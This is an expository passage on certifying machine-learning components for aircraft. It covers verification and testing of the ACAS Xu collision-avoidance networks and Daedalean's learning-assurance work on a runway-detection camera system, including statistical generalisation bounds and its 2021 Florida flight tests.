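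In 2016, Julian, Kochenderfer, Owen and two co-workers proposed training a neural network to imitate the table and storing only the network's weights. The 2018 version has seven inputs, six hidden layers and five outputs, one for each advisory's score. Its roughly 600,000 parameters fit in 2.4 MB, a thousandth of the table's size. Training with squared error, the usual measure, worked poorly because the best two advisories often have nearly equal scores, so a tiny error can change which one scores best. The resulting network matched only 72–74% of the table's turn advisories. Adding a heavier penalty for errors that pushed the best score down or the others up raised this to 90–94%. Over the whole table, including the many situations that need no turn, the network's advice differed from the table's in 2.02% of cases.

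The single network took 50 times as long as a table lookup, so the researchers split the job among 45 small networks, one for each combination of nine vertical-separation times and five previous advisories. Only one of them runs at a time. They compared the networks with the table in 10 million simulated encounters:

| Version | Near mid-air collisions per 10,000 encounters | Encounters where the turn advice reversed | Relative running time |
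|---|---|---|---|
| Table | 1.47 | 2.7% | 1 |
| 45 networks, first training | 1.85 | 4.8% | 0.97 |
| 45 networks, improved training | 1.45 | 3.1% | 0.97 |

Part of the improvement came from removing an abrupt penalty from the training data and applying it afterwards in ordinary code, since a small network has trouble reproducing a sudden jump. Julian and colleagues credit the network's slight advantage over the table to the network's smoothness. The table rounds each situation to the nearest stored point, while the network gives a value for every point in between.

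### Testing against the requirements

Requirement-based testing works better here than for most software. The network must give the same advisory as the table, so every table entry is a test case with a known answer.

In *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) found faults in five of the widely used ACAS Xu networks by comparing them with the table at every point. The networks agreed with the table 92–99% of the time where its advice was "clear of conflict", but only 57–70% of the time where it advised a turn. An overall average hides this difference because the advice in most of the table is "clear of conflict".

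These figures are much worse than Julian and colleagues' 90–94% for turns, but the comparison may be unfair. Boniol and colleagues used a table with nearly 90 million situations for each previous advisory, against about 24 million in the 2018 work, so the networks may have learned from a different version of the table. Even so, 2.02% of 120 million is about 2.4 million situations in which the 2018 network broke its requirement. When a test fails in ordinary software, a programmer can look for the faulty line, but a developer of a network has to retrain it and run every test again.

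### Weights without low-level requirements

The requirement to avoid collisions can be traced to the table, and the table's divisions can be traced to 45 networks, each responsible for a stated part of it. In the version that most verification researchers use, each network has six hidden layers of 50 neurons, and its 13,305 weights and biases (constants added to each sum) can't be traced to a requirement. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer make the same point about airborne networks generally in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. All three work for aerospace companies, which would have to produce the missing traceability evidence.

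### Full coverage from one test

Structural coverage has the reverse problem, since a few inputs exercise all of a network's code. A layer of two neurons shows how little that proves. Suppose a system has to alert when another aircraft is less than one mile to the left or right. Let x be the aircraft's position in miles, positive to the right and negative to the left. Two neurons can calculate the distance d:

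n₁ = max(0, x), n₂ = max(0, −x), d = n₁ + n₂.

The function max(0, ·) is called a ReLU, and the ACAS Xu networks use it too. A neuron is "on" when its output is above zero. The code for this layer loops over the neurons. For each one, it multiplies x by the neuron's weight (1 for the first neuron, −1 for the second) and replaces the result with zero if it is negative.

One test at x = 3 covers all of this code. The first neuron takes the "keep" branch and the second takes the "replace" branch, so every statement runs and both outcomes of the only decision occur. Because that decision has a single condition, the test also achieves MC/DC. The code returns the correct answer, d = 3.

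Suppose training had set the second weight to −5 instead of −1. The test at x = 3 still gives d = 3, and coverage is still 100%. But an aircraft half a mile to the left gives d = 2.5, and the system stays silent. Testers who worked from the requirement would probably try an aircraft on the left, but the coverage figure wouldn't show that this test was missing. In ordinary software the distinction between left and right would usually appear as a branch in the code, and coverage analysis would show that the left-hand case was untested. Here the distinction is in the weights, which are data, so coverage analysis misses it.

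In their 2017 paper on the testing tool DeepXplore, Pei and colleagues proposed neuron coverage as a replacement. It is the share of neurons that at least one test has switched on. It works well for the two-neuron layer. The test at x = 3 scores only 50%, and to raise the score a tester has to put an aircraft on the left, where x = −3 gives d = 15 and exposes the fault.

Neuron coverage is a weaker measure for larger networks, because it ignores which neurons are on together. The 300 neurons of an ACAS Xu network have 2³⁰⁰ possible on-off patterns, or about 10⁹⁰, while a few inputs may be enough to switch each neuron on once. Harel-Canada and colleagues tested in 2020 whether raising neuron coverage improved a set of tests, and found that it led to fewer detected defects, less natural inputs and a more uneven spread of outputs. A low score is also hard to act on, because a neuron that never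 switches on in testing may do so only in situations that cannot occur.

### Proving properties with Reluplex

Formal verification replaces samples of a network's behaviour with a proof about a whole range of inputs. The engineer describes a violation, and a program either finds an input that produces it or proves that none exists. For the faulty layer above, a violation is a position between −1 and 1 where d is 1 or more. Once it is settled which neurons are on, each max disappears and only simple equations remain:

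- With neuron 1 on and neuron 2 off, x is positive and d = x, which cannot reach 1 while x is below 1.
- With neuron 1 off and neuron 2 on, x is negative and d = −5x, which is above 1 for any x below −0.2. The position x = −0.5 is a counterexample.
- The neurons cannot both be on, and both are off only at x = 0, where d = 0.

With the correct weight of −1, the second case becomes d = −x, which cannot reach 1 either. No case has a solution, so the layer is correct for every position in the range, including untested ones.

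Checking every combination of "on" and "off" neurons is infeasible for a network of 300. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) extends the simplex method, a standard way of solving systems of linear equations and inequalities. The program first allows mismatches between neurons' inputs and outputs, then repairs them one at a time. It splits a neuron into separate "on" and "off" cases only after five repairs have failed to resolve its mismatch. It also keeps calculating tighter limits on each value, which often show that a neuron can never switch. After the program had split about a tenth of the neurons, these limits often determined whether each of the others was on or off.

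Katz and colleagues checked ten properties on the 45 networks. Boniol and colleagues later checked the same properties on the exact table, which has five parts, one for each previous advisory.

| Property | Networks checked | Reluplex result | Total time | In the exact table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower aircraft: "clear of conflict" scores well | 45 | Proved for 41, timed out on 4 | 110 hours | Fails in 3 parts |
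| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" never scores worst | 36 | Proved for 1, fails for 35 | 23 hours | Fails in 3 parts |
| 3 and 4. Aircraft straight ahead: never "clear of conflict" | 42 for each | Proved for all | 11 hours | Holds |
| 5. Aircraft near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours | Fails in 2 parts |
| 7. Large vertical separation: no strong turn | 1 | Timed out | none given | Fails in 2 parts |
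| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | Fails | 11 hours | Holds |
| 6, 9 and 10. Consistent advice in other regions | 1 for each | Proved | 83 hours | Holds |

The failure of property 8 was the most useful result. Reluplex produced an input for which the network's output differed from the table's, confirming a discrepancy also seen in simulations. The researchers planned to fix it by retraining. They judged the 35 failures of property 2 acceptable, because the networks were strongly biased toward repeating the previous advisory even when the other aircraft was far away.

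Reluplex also had limits as certification evidence. It used rounded arithmetic, so its proofs were not strictly guaranteed. Katz and colleagues also proved that the general verification problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network. Later tools are much faster on networks of this size. In the early 2020s, the leading entries in a yearly competition settled nearly all the ACAS Xu queries in under two minutes each. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the latest round, in which the organisers ran every tool on the same cloud hardware. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) builds on the Reluplex method to verify convolutional networks, which are often used for images.

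Faster tools do not help an engineer choose the right properties, and the last column of the table shows why that choice matters. The collision-avoidance table itself breaks property 5 after some previous advisories, so a network that does the same is working as required if its job is to match that table, but both are wrong if property 5 is the requirement. The evidence is stronger for some rows than others. Properties 1 and 2 concern scores, while Boniol and colleagues' compressed table keeps only the winning advisory, so they presumably checked a restated version. But properties 5 and 7 concern the advisory itself, and Reluplex had checked each of them on only one of the 45 networks.

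### The same table without learning

Boniol and colleagues could check the whole table because they had compressed it exactly, using binary decision diagrams instead of a neural network. Such a diagram finds an answer by testing one binary digit of the input at a time, and it stores identical branches only once. This suits ACAS Xu because neighbouring situations usually have the same advisory. Each of the table's five parts shrank from 944 MB to between 1.8 and 2.8 MB, or about 12 MB in total. They then generated C code from the diagrams and checked it against every entry in the table.

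The saving is smaller than it looks because the diagrams drop the scores. Boniol and colleagues put the fair comparison at about 94 MB for each part. When several aircraft are nearby, ACAS Xu combines the scores for each one to choose a single advisory, so a diagram that stores only the winning advisory can handle just one intruder. For a single intruder, the exact method removes the main reason for using a network, because 12 MB is already well below the 120 MB target.

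### Safety Nets: checking every point on the grid

Formal tools have proved selected properties of collision-avoidance networks but not complete agreement with the table, according to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, German Aerospace Center, August 2026). The study gets complete agreement in a simpler way, by running the trained network on every point of the grid and recording the correction for each wrong answer in a small table called the safety net. In operation, the system checks the safety net first and runs the network only if the situation is not there.

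Christensen and colleagues applied this to two open-source systems modelled on early ACAS X prototypes, one for horizontal turns and one for climbs and descents.

| | Horizontal | Vertical |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points for each network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Network agrees with the table | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.2 MiB | 1.4 MiB |
| Size of the safety net | 1.5 MiB | 221.4 MiB |
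| Average time for each answer on a desktop processor | 20 microseconds | 46 microseconds |

By these figures, the horizontal system stores about 7,500 exceptions and the vertical one about 800,000. Both fit in a current flight computer with 512 MB of memory, and a more compact file format could shrink the vertical system to an estimated 20 MiB. A less accurate network would need a larger safety net, but the system as a whole would be just as correct.

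Christensen and colleagues match the method to the objectives in EASA's guidance on machine learning. One objective requires a limit on how much worse a model might perform on new data than in training. Statistical estimates of that limit are usually too loose to be useful for large networks, but here the gap is zero because the grid contains no new data. Two others require verification against requirements, one for the trained model and one for the version built into the system, and they offer the complete sweep as evidence for both. They also count it towards the objectives on stability and robustness.

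The argument is sound for the grid but has gaps elsewhere. The system rounds each real measurement to a grid point before it answers, so the guarantee does not show that rounding is safe. Rounding also gives up the smoothness that Julian and colleagues thought made their network better than the table. The best networks in the study learned only which advisory has the top score, so they too lack the scores needed to handle several intruders. EASA's guidance so far covers only software whose failure would be minor or major, but Christensen and colleagues say a wrong advisory could be catastrophic.

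Size is another obstacle. The horizontal test system fixes both aircraft at 200 feet per second. Christensen and colleagues estimate that the full range of ACAS Xu would need about 1.2 billion grid points for each network instead of 53,792. If a network still got 0.35% of them wrong, the safety net would hold 4.2 million exceptions for each of the 40 networks. Each exception takes 21 bytes to store five inputs and an advisory, so the total would be about 3.5 GB, more than the table the networks were meant to replace.

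The sweep fails for camera images. A black-and-white picture of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades for each pixel, has 256¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible versions, a number with more than 24,000 digits. Nobody could list them all, and no table gives the correct answers for them. The sweep works for ACAS Xu because the system has few inputs and its engineers had already solved the problem by other means. Developers usually choose machine learning for problems with many inputs and no existing solution.

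### From the trained model to the flight code

Proofs and tests of a trained network apply to the aircraft only if the code on board behaves in the same way. Developers train networks in software such as PyTorch on powerful processors, then convert them for a small certified computer that has a different processor and often uses less precise numbers. A network makes thousands of additions for every answer, and even their order can change the result. In 32-bit arithmetic, (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1, but 100,000,000 + (−100,000,000 + 1) gives 0, because the format cannot represent 99,999,999 and rounds it to 100,000,000.

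Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, define what a faithful conversion has to achieve. The designer sets a limit R on each measure of error and tests the trained model against it. The converted model preserves the original's meaning if it follows an unambiguous description of the network and still meets every limit. For the largest single error, the calculation is simple. If f is the correct answer, f₁ the trained model and f₂ the flight code, then

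|f − f₂| ≤ |f − f₁| + |f₁ − f₂|.

If the error limit is 0.10 and the trained model is never wrong by more than 0.07, the flight code can differ from the trained model by up to 0.03. If the trained model's error reaches 0.10, the code has to reproduce the model exactly.

How closely the code can match depends on how much of the calculation the developer specifies. Valot and colleagues distinguish four levels, each of which adds to the one before:

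- the mathematical formulas alone
- the number format, and what happens when a result is too large for it
- the order of every individual operation
- the assignment of operations to parts of the processor, including how each one rounds.

At the last level, the two models' outputs match bit for bit. This requires rebuilding the training software's exact behaviour, which takes a lot of work that applies to only one version of that software. The researchers, several of whom work at Airbus Helicopters, found on industrial examples that converted models could satisfy the same properties even with less precise numbers. However, they measured the differences on a set of test inputs, so the guarantee depends on the quality of that set.

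ACAS Xu is sensitive to rounding differences because it chooses between scores that are often almost equal. A difference far too small to matter in a measurement can turn "weak left" into "weak right". Christensen and colleagues trained and timed their system on a workstation, so an applicant would have to repeat the sweep on the flight computer or show that the two computers give identical results. The small input space keeps the sweep short enough to repeat. At 20 microseconds a point, checking all 2.15 million horizontal grid points takes less than a minute on a desktop, and a processor a thousand times slower would finish in half a day.

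### Overarching Properties

There can therefore be good evidence for ACAS Xu networks that does not correspond to DO-178C's objectives on low-level requirements and code coverage. The FAA's *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (June 2026) reports on a research project that ran from September 2021 to September 2024. It evaluates existing verification methods and recommends new standards and certification processes specific to AI, as well as more research on monitoring systems in operation. The project ended before the Safety Nets study and the exact compression of the table appeared, so its assessment does not take them into account.

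A more radical response is to drop the list of objectives and ask for the conclusions that the list was meant to support. The FAA and NASA are considering three Overarching Properties as the basis for an alternative means of compliance:

- Intent: the defined behaviour of the product is what its users and the surrounding system need.
- Correctness: the product does what that definition says, under the conditions it can be expected to meet.
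- Innocuity: anything in the product that the definition does not call for has no unacceptable effect on safety.

Innocuity is the property most relevant to neural networks. An applicant could argue that any behavior beyond the requirements is harmless, instead of tracing each weight to a requirement. For ACAS Xu, a complete sweep of the grid would support both correctness and innocuity at the grid points. To establish intent, someone would still have to decide whether the table or the list of properties describes what the drone should do.

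Engineers at GE have tried the idea on a harder problem for the FAA. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical aircraft that uses three cameras and neural networks to line itself up with the centre of the runway after touchdown. The engineers assign the system Level A, the strictest level. For each property, they build an argument connecting the network's accuracy, robustness and training data to the hazards facing the whole aircraft. Their earlier trial was at Level D, where a failure has minor consequences.

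The approach gives applicants more freedom, but it makes approval harder to predict. Two applicants with similar products could submit different arguments, and the authority would need a consistent way to decide which were good enough. DO-178C provides little precedent, given the gaps Holloway and Graydon found in its reasoning. Rewriting the argument also creates no new evidence, so an applicant with a camera-based network still has to show correctness for images that nobody has tested. Paul and colleagues' system is hypothetical, and they say the approach needs more work before it is robust and practical across different levels of risk.

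## Learning assurance: a network that finds the runway

Developers have to test the network on a sample of camera images and argue that the results hold for all the others, because they cannot check every possible image the way they can check every point on a collision-avoidance grid.

EASA began working out what such an argument should contain in 2019, together with Daedalean, a Zurich start-up that was building a visual landing system for small aircraft. EASA published their first joint report, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks* (CoDANN), in March 2020, with the landing system as its example. The second, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), covers a project that ended in May 2021 and uses a system that spots other aircraft as its example.

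The two projects developed the idea of learning assurance. EASA's 2024 concept paper on machine learning defines it as planned and systematic actions that show, with adequate confidence, that "errors in a data-driven learning process have been identified and corrected". The learned component must also meet its requirements at a stated level of performance and show that it is robust enough and generalises well enough to data it was not trained on.

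*Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) describes the fullest public example of the method, a joint project between Daedalean and the FAA. Daedalean's staff wrote the report, so the developer was assessing its own product. The FAA does not treat the findings as policy.

### What the system does

The camera takes six 12.3-megapixel pictures a second. One network searches each picture for runways and draws a box around any it finds. Ordinary software tracks the boxes from frame to frame. Once the pilot or the flight plan has selected a runway, the software cuts out that part of the picture, shrinks it to 128 by 128 pixels and passes it to a second network.

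The second network reduces the picture to six numbers. Two give the point where the runway's sides would meet if extended to the horizon, three are angles, and the last is the position of the threshold, the near end of the runway. Geometry turns these into the aircraft's position and orientation. The calculation needs the runway's real width, which comes from a database, because a narrow runway close by looks the same as a wide one further away. A Kalman filter, a standard method that combines each new measurement with a prediction from the aircraft's motion, then smooths the result.

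The second network is four networks of the same design, each with about 2.25 million weights, which Daedalean trained from different random starting points. The system averages their answers, and strong disagreement among them is a sign that the picture is unlike the training data. All the weights stay fixed in flight, so repeated landings at a new airport don't improve the system's performance there.

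This division of labour leaves the networks less to learn and makes their output easier to check. The display draws the runway's outline over the camera picture. If the outline fits and the database is right, the calculated position must be about right, whatever happened inside the network.

Balduzzi and colleagues assessed two uses of the system. When it advises a pilot flying by sight in daylight, its worst failure is guidance that looks plausible but is wrong. They classed this failure as major, which led to Level C, because the pilot should notice the error by looking out of the window. When the system steers an aircraft with no pilot, the same error could fly the aircraft into the ground, which is catastrophic and calls for Level A. For now, EASA accepts no learned components at Levels A and B, so only the advisory use is open to an applicant.

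### From a V to a W

Engineers often draw aircraft development as a V. The left arm goes down from the aircraft's requirements to the code, and the right arm comes back up through tests against each level of requirements. The CoDANN projects added a peak in the middle, where developers verify the trained model before they convert it for the aircraft. The resulting W has these steps:

1. Requirements management: engineers decide what the learned component has to do and under which conditions.
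2. Data management: they collect, label and divide the data.
3. Learning process management: they choose the error measures, their target values, the candidate designs and the training software.
4. Model training: they train candidates and pick one.
5. Learning process verification: they test that one model on data that played no part in steps 3 and 4.
6. Model implementation: they convert it for the flight computer.
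7. Inference model verification and integration: they repeat the tests on the converted model, and check its timing and its fit with the surrounding software.
8. Independent data and learning verification: they check that the data matched the requirements and that the test data stayed out of training.
9. Requirements verification: they test the finished component, as in any aircraft project.

Steps 1 and 9 are ordinary aircraft engineering. A team may go back to an earlier step, for instance to collect more images after a disappointing training run, as long as it records the change and checks whether its earlier evidence still holds.

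### Requirements about pictures

Daedalean's engineers sorted the requirements for the second network into two groups. One group covers the conventional program that runs the network, which must, for example, produce an answer in less than 5 milliseconds. DO-178C applies to that program as it would to any other. The other group describes the pictures that the network has to handle, and these requirements come from the operational design domain:

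| Condition | Declared range |
|---|---|
| Distance to the runway | 0.3 to 2 nautical miles |
| Height above the ground | 100 to 2,300 feet |
| Angle of descent | 2.5 to 8 degrees |
| Sideways angle from the centreline | up to 5 degrees |
| Heading relative to the runway | up to 30 degrees |
| Pitch and roll | up to 20 and 30 degrees |
| Sun | more than 5 degrees above the horizon |
| Visibility | at least 4 km |
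| Runway | hard surface, marked, in the database |

Further requirements set limits on each picture's brightness, contrast and sharpness, which ordinary code can measure in flight.

Each line of the table gives a range that the team uses to choose which pictures to collect. The system also uses this range in flight to decide when to stop giving guidance, because the test results don't apply to pictures taken outside it.

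### Data in place of traceability

The team collected more than 200,000 real pictures at 14 airports in Europe and the United States, and generated another 30,000 by computer. A trained person needed about 20 seconds to mark the runway in each real picture, so the labelling took roughly 1,100 hours.

For this data, the team borrowed quality rules that aviation already applied to navigation databases. The labels must be accurate. The data must be complete, meaning it covers the whole operational design domain, and representative, meaning conditions appear in it about as often as they will in service. One team requested labels and another produced them. The first team then inspected a random sample from each batch and could only accept or reject the whole batch, so it could not simply fix the errors it found.

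Every stored file carries a digital fingerprint and the fingerprints of the files it came from, so an engineer can trace the network on the aircraft back to the data set used to train it, the people who labelled the pictures and the flights on which the pictures were taken.

In ordinary code, the requirement to find runways between 0.3 and 2 nautical miles away would lead to a low-level requirement and then to lines of code. For the network, it leads to a data requirement, followed by pictures taken at those distances, an analysis of how well they cover the range, and test results at each distance. In their comparison with DO-178C, Balduzzi and colleagues supplement the objectives on low-level requirements with a review of the data sets and the model's design. They supplement the objectives on structural coverage with an analysis of how well the test data cover the operating conditions. But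 the chain from requirement to test results still has a gap at the training run, since nobody can say which pictures gave a particular weight its value.

To measure coverage, the team divided each of three position parameters into ten intervals, giving 1,000 boxes. About 700 contained at least one picture. Many of the empty boxes represented approaches that are dangerous to fly, such as a steep descent from far off the centreline. The team also had too few pictures of bad weather and none of deserts or of runways wider than 50 metres. Computer-generated pictures can fill such gaps, but they are evidence about real flying only to the extent that they resemble real pictures.

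Data coverage is a weaker check than it looks, because the number of boxes grows very fast with each added parameter. Six parameters with ten intervals each make a million boxes, and 200,000 pictures could fill at most a fifth of them. If the team added the height and direction of the sun, also with ten intervals each, there would be 100 million boxes.

Data coverage also depends on a list of conditions that people wrote, so it can only expose gaps in conditions someone has already named. Code coverage can expose a branch that nobody had thought about, because the branch is in the program even if no test reaches it. On a test flight in Florida, the system briefly mistook a river with two bridges for a runway with its two ends. A team could have covered every condition on its list and still had no picture like that.

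Labels are another weak point. If annotators consistently mark the threshold a little too far down the runway, the network learns the same mistake, and testing doesn't reveal it because the same people labelled the test pictures. To catch such errors, Daedalean planned to compare labels with independent sources such as satellite positioning.

### Training, validation and test pictures

Developers divide their pictures into three sets. They use the training set to adjust the weights, the validation set to compare candidate models, and the test set to measure the model they choose. The validation and test sets have to be separate because a team that tries many designs and keeps the one with the best score has, in effect, fitted its choice to the pictures that produced the score.

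Daedalean used about 85% of its pictures for training, and cropped, rotated and brightened them to make about 100 million training examples. The company's account of training its first network shows how much the validation pictures influence a design. The first version's error fell on the training pictures but rose on the validation pictures, so it was memorising. A simpler version, trained on more heavily altered pictures, did worse on both sets. The third closed most of the gap but missed its target, and the fourth, with a lower learning rate and more altered pictures, reached it.

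The second network had six validation sets of about 2,000 pictures each. This is how far out it was, part-way through training, when it located the threshold:

| Validation pictures | Median error (pixels) | Error exceeded in 5% of pictures | Errors within the network's own margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pictures held back from the training flights | 1.6 | 18.3 | 76% |
| Held-back approaches at Buochs, Switzerland | 1.1 | 31.9 | 80% |
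| Held-back approaches in Florida | 1.8 | 12.9 | 63% |
| Held-back approaches at Brno, Czech Republic | 5.8 | 51.6 | 28% |
| Runways that were not in the training data | 17.3 | 312.5 | 27% |

The margin in the last column is one standard deviation, so about 68% of errors should fall inside it. The network's errors were about ten times larger on new runways than on familiar ones, and its margins did not widen nearly enough to reflect this. Balduzzi and colleagues concluded that the network had memorised some features of the training runways and needed more data, a simpler design or more heavily altered pictures.

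The first row is also the least informative, because some of the held-back pictures were taken a fraction of a second before or after a training picture and were nearly identical to it. A developer who reported only that row would have seen a good result and missed the problem.

The team examined each of the worst errors. Most came from runways so far away that they were a blur, or so close that they were outside the declared range. In one case the network was right and the human label was wrong. The team also blurred different parts of the pictures to see which the network relied on. Blurring the runway usually hurt accuracy far more than blurring the background, although the horizon mattered too. This is useful evidence that the network relied on the right parts of the picture, but it doesn't measure how often the network will be right.

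Daedalean never collected a test set because the product was still being designed and the labelling would have been expensive. The team instead treated its validation results as if they were test results, so the project shows how step 5 works but does not complete it.

### Moving the network to the aircraft

Daedalean trained its networks in TensorFlow, a common machine-learning program, and used Apache TVM to convert them for the aircraft's computer. It then planned to run the converted networks on the same data sets as the originals and look for differences in the results. Testing the converted networks, which are the ones that will fly, also reduces how much a reviewer has to trust the training software, because an error in TensorFlow that harmed a network would show up in the test results.

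Cima and colleagues also treat this step as one where a guarantee can be lost. The flight computer in the FAA project ran the networks fast enough without shrinking them or making their weights less precise, but only because it used a graphics processor, which is hard to certify. EASA's 2024 version of the CoDANN II report adds an appendix on using these chips. The program that ran the networks in Florida was not written to DO-178C either.

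### How much a test set can prove

Suppose that a network's answer for each picture counts as either right or wrong. Let p be the share it would get wrong over all the pictures it could meet in operation, and let p̂ be the share it gets wrong in a test on n pictures. A test can be lucky. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, limits the chance that it makes the network look better than it is by ε or more:

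P(p − p̂ ≥ ε) ≤ e^(−2nε²).

Calling the right-hand side δ and solving for ε gives the margin that a developer has to add. With probability at least 1 − δ,

p ≤ p̂ + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

With 100,000 test pictures and an accepted one-in-a-million chance of being misled (δ = 10⁻⁶), ln(1/δ) is 13.8. Dividing by 200,000 gives 0.000069, and the square root is 0.0083, a margin of about 0.8 percentage points. Outside that one-in-a-million chance, a network that got 1% of the test pictures wrong will get at most about 1.8% wrong in operation.

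The formula does not include the number of weights or the training method. The bound holds for any model that the test pictures did not influence.

A margin of 0.8 points is large for aircraft, where the accepted rate is 10⁻⁵ per flight hour for a major failure and 10⁻⁹ for a catastrophic one. The camera takes 21,600 pictures an hour, and 0.8% of those is about 180. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of pictures, so halving it takes four times as many. Shrinking it to 10⁻⁵ per picture would take 69 billion pictures, or about 365 years of continuous filming at six a second.

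A perfect test score allows a better calculation. A network with error rate p gets n pictures right in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so with confidence 1 − δ, p is at most about ln(1/δ)/n. For 100,000 pictures without an error, the bound is 0.014%, or three bad pictures an hour. Showing a rate of 10⁻⁹ per picture would take 14 billion pictures, or about 73 years of filming, and a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour is much stricter still.

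A landing can still succeed if the first network misreads a picture, because the tracker and the filter are designed to compensate for occasional mistakes. Balduzzi and colleagues calculated how much they help, assuming that the network misses the runway in 10% of pictures, at random. If the tracker drops the runway after five misses in a row, the chance of this happening within five minutes is 1.6%. If it waits for ten misses, the chance falls to about 1.6 in 10 million. A network with a mediocre error rate can therefore be part of a reliable system, and building such a system is the most promising way to close the gap between 0.8 points and the rates in the regulations.

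The project calculated its own bound differently. The team assumed that the second network's errors follow a bell curve, which its plots roughly supported except at the extremes, and put limits on the average error and its spread. The calculation used a hypothetical test set of a million pictures and assumed that it would give the same results as the much smaller validation sets. It also left out one runway, where the errors were clearly biased. Collecting the million pictures would take about 46 hours of flying with a runway in view, and labelling them would take 20 people about six weeks.

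### The independence assumption

Hoeffding's inequality holds only if the test pictures are independent of one another and come from the same mixture of conditions as the pictures in service. Film from an aircraft does not automatically meet either requirement.

Two pictures taken a sixth of a second apart are nearly identical, so a network that gets one wrong will probably get the next one wrong too. The team found that the second network's errors stayed correlated for about three seconds, or 18 pictures. As a rough correction, 100,000 consecutive pictures then count as about 5,600 independent ones, and the margin grows from 0.8 to 3.5 percentage points.

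The same problem undermines the calculation for the tracker, which Balduzzi and colleagues simplified by treating each picture as independent of the others. Ten pictures take less than two seconds. If the first network's misses last as long as the second network's errors, ten misses in a row will happen whenever glare or a shadow briefly disrupts the network.

Pictures of the same runway are also related, however far apart in time they were taken. In the extreme case, where each airport counts as a single sample, the formula gives a margin of 70 percentage points for 14 airports, which is too wide to be useful. The real margin is somewhere between 3.5 and 70 points, and the large errors on new runways suggest that it is not close to 3.5. For a given budget, a developer would learn more from ten approaches at each of 100 runways than from 1,000 approaches at one.

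It is even harder to prove that the data match the mix of conditions in service, because that mix depends on where customers will fly, and no formula can check the match. Much of the work in the W-shaped process, from the table of operating limits to the coverage analysis, aims to make this assumption believable. Daedalean also built a detector that uses disagreement among the four networks to reject unfamiliar pictures in flight. It separated real runways from false detections well, but the runways it wrongly rejected were mostly very near, very far away or hard to see, which are the cases where a pilot would most want help.

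### Bounds based on complexity

In principle, a developer could skip the test set and calculate a bound on the network's error from the training pictures and the network's design. Such bounds are much looser because training fits the weights to those same pictures. The calculation has to cover every network that training might have produced, in case the actual one does well on the training pictures but poorly on new ones.

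If there are M possible networks, the chance that at least one of them looks better than it is by ε is at most M times as large as before. The margin becomes

√((ln M + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

A small M barely widens the margin. A team that compares 100 finished models on the same 100,000 pictures raises its margin from 0.83 to 0.96 percentage points. But one of Daedalean's networks has 2.25 million weights, and if each is a 32-bit number, there are 2 to the power of 72 million possible networks. Then ln M is about 50 million, and with 200,000 training pictures the margin is more than 1,100 percentage points. Since no error rate can exceed 100%, a margin this wide puts no useful limit on the network's error rate. Getting the margin below 100 points would take 25 million independent pictures. The 100 million altered copies do not count toward that number because they all derive from the same photographs.

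Sharper versions take into account that a trained network is simpler than its number of weights suggests, but they are still weak. Balduzzi and colleagues cite one from 2019 that could guarantee only about 5% accuracy on a standard image-recognition test where the network scored 65%. They recommend getting the guarantee from held-out pictures and using complexity measures mainly to spot needlessly complicated models.

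EASA's concept paper includes an objective, LM-04, under which EASA asks applicants for quantified generalisation bounds. EASA acknowledges in the paper's notes that, for large networks, the bounds from learning theory are loose unless the developer has an unreasonable amount of data. It also cites LM-04 to explain why models trained without labels may at first be used only in Level D software.

The agency hoped that research would supply some of the missing methods, particularly the EU-funded project Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), which ran until 2024. MLEAP examined how to judge whether data are complete and representative, how to measure generalisation and how to assess robustness. Its test cases were speech recognition for air traffic control, the inspection of aircraft for damage, and ACAS Xu. The first two have the same sampling problem as the runway pictures.

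### Eighteen approaches in Florida

On 31 March 2021, a Cessna 182 with the camera under its right wing flew 18 approaches at airports on Florida's Atlantic coast, with two FAA staff on board to watch the display. The test plan included runways from the training data, runways outside it, and deliberately rough flying.

On the first approach, to a familiar runway, the system detected the runway 1.9 nautical miles out and mostly agreed with satellite positioning to within 0.3 degrees. When the pilot swerved on purpose, it lost track of the runway for a few seconds. The prototype's computer was so slow that the first network ran only once every 1.4 seconds, and the software had to estimate the runway's position in between.

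At Vero Beach, which was not in the training data, the system worked on two of four approaches to one runway. On the other two, it also detected the parallel runway and could not determine which was correct. Its uncertainty rose and it gave no guidance, which is safe but unhelpful to a pilot. It worked well on all the approaches to the parallel runway, despite glare from a low sun.

One error on those approaches came from the database, which ordinary data standards already cover, rather than the learned part of the system. The recorded runway width was slightly wrong, so the system slightly underestimated its distance and height, and nothing warned the crew. Balduzzi and colleagues had classed this kind of error, wrong guidance without a warning, as major.

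The last approaches took place around and after sunset, outside the declared range. The system found the runway at shorter and shorter distances, and on the final landing it did not find it. The FAA's pilots pointed out that they could see the runway in the evening light when the system could not detect it. The detector that was supposed to reject unfamiliar pictures was unfinished, and the team had switched it off.

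Eighteen approaches are weak evidence of reliability. Even if every one had been perfect, the failure rate could still be as high as one approach in six, at 95% confidence. The flights were more useful for finding faults that the data sets had not shown, such as the confusion between parallel runways and the river with its bridges.

### What became of the product

In its published roadmap, Daedalean aimed to have the landing system certified at Level C in 2023. The system missed that target and does not appear to have been certified by late 2026. Destinus, a European maker of military drones, agreed to buy Daedalean in 2025. The landing system remains in EASA's concept paper as a worked example of how an applicant might meet the paper's objectives.

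## The European rule against learning in service

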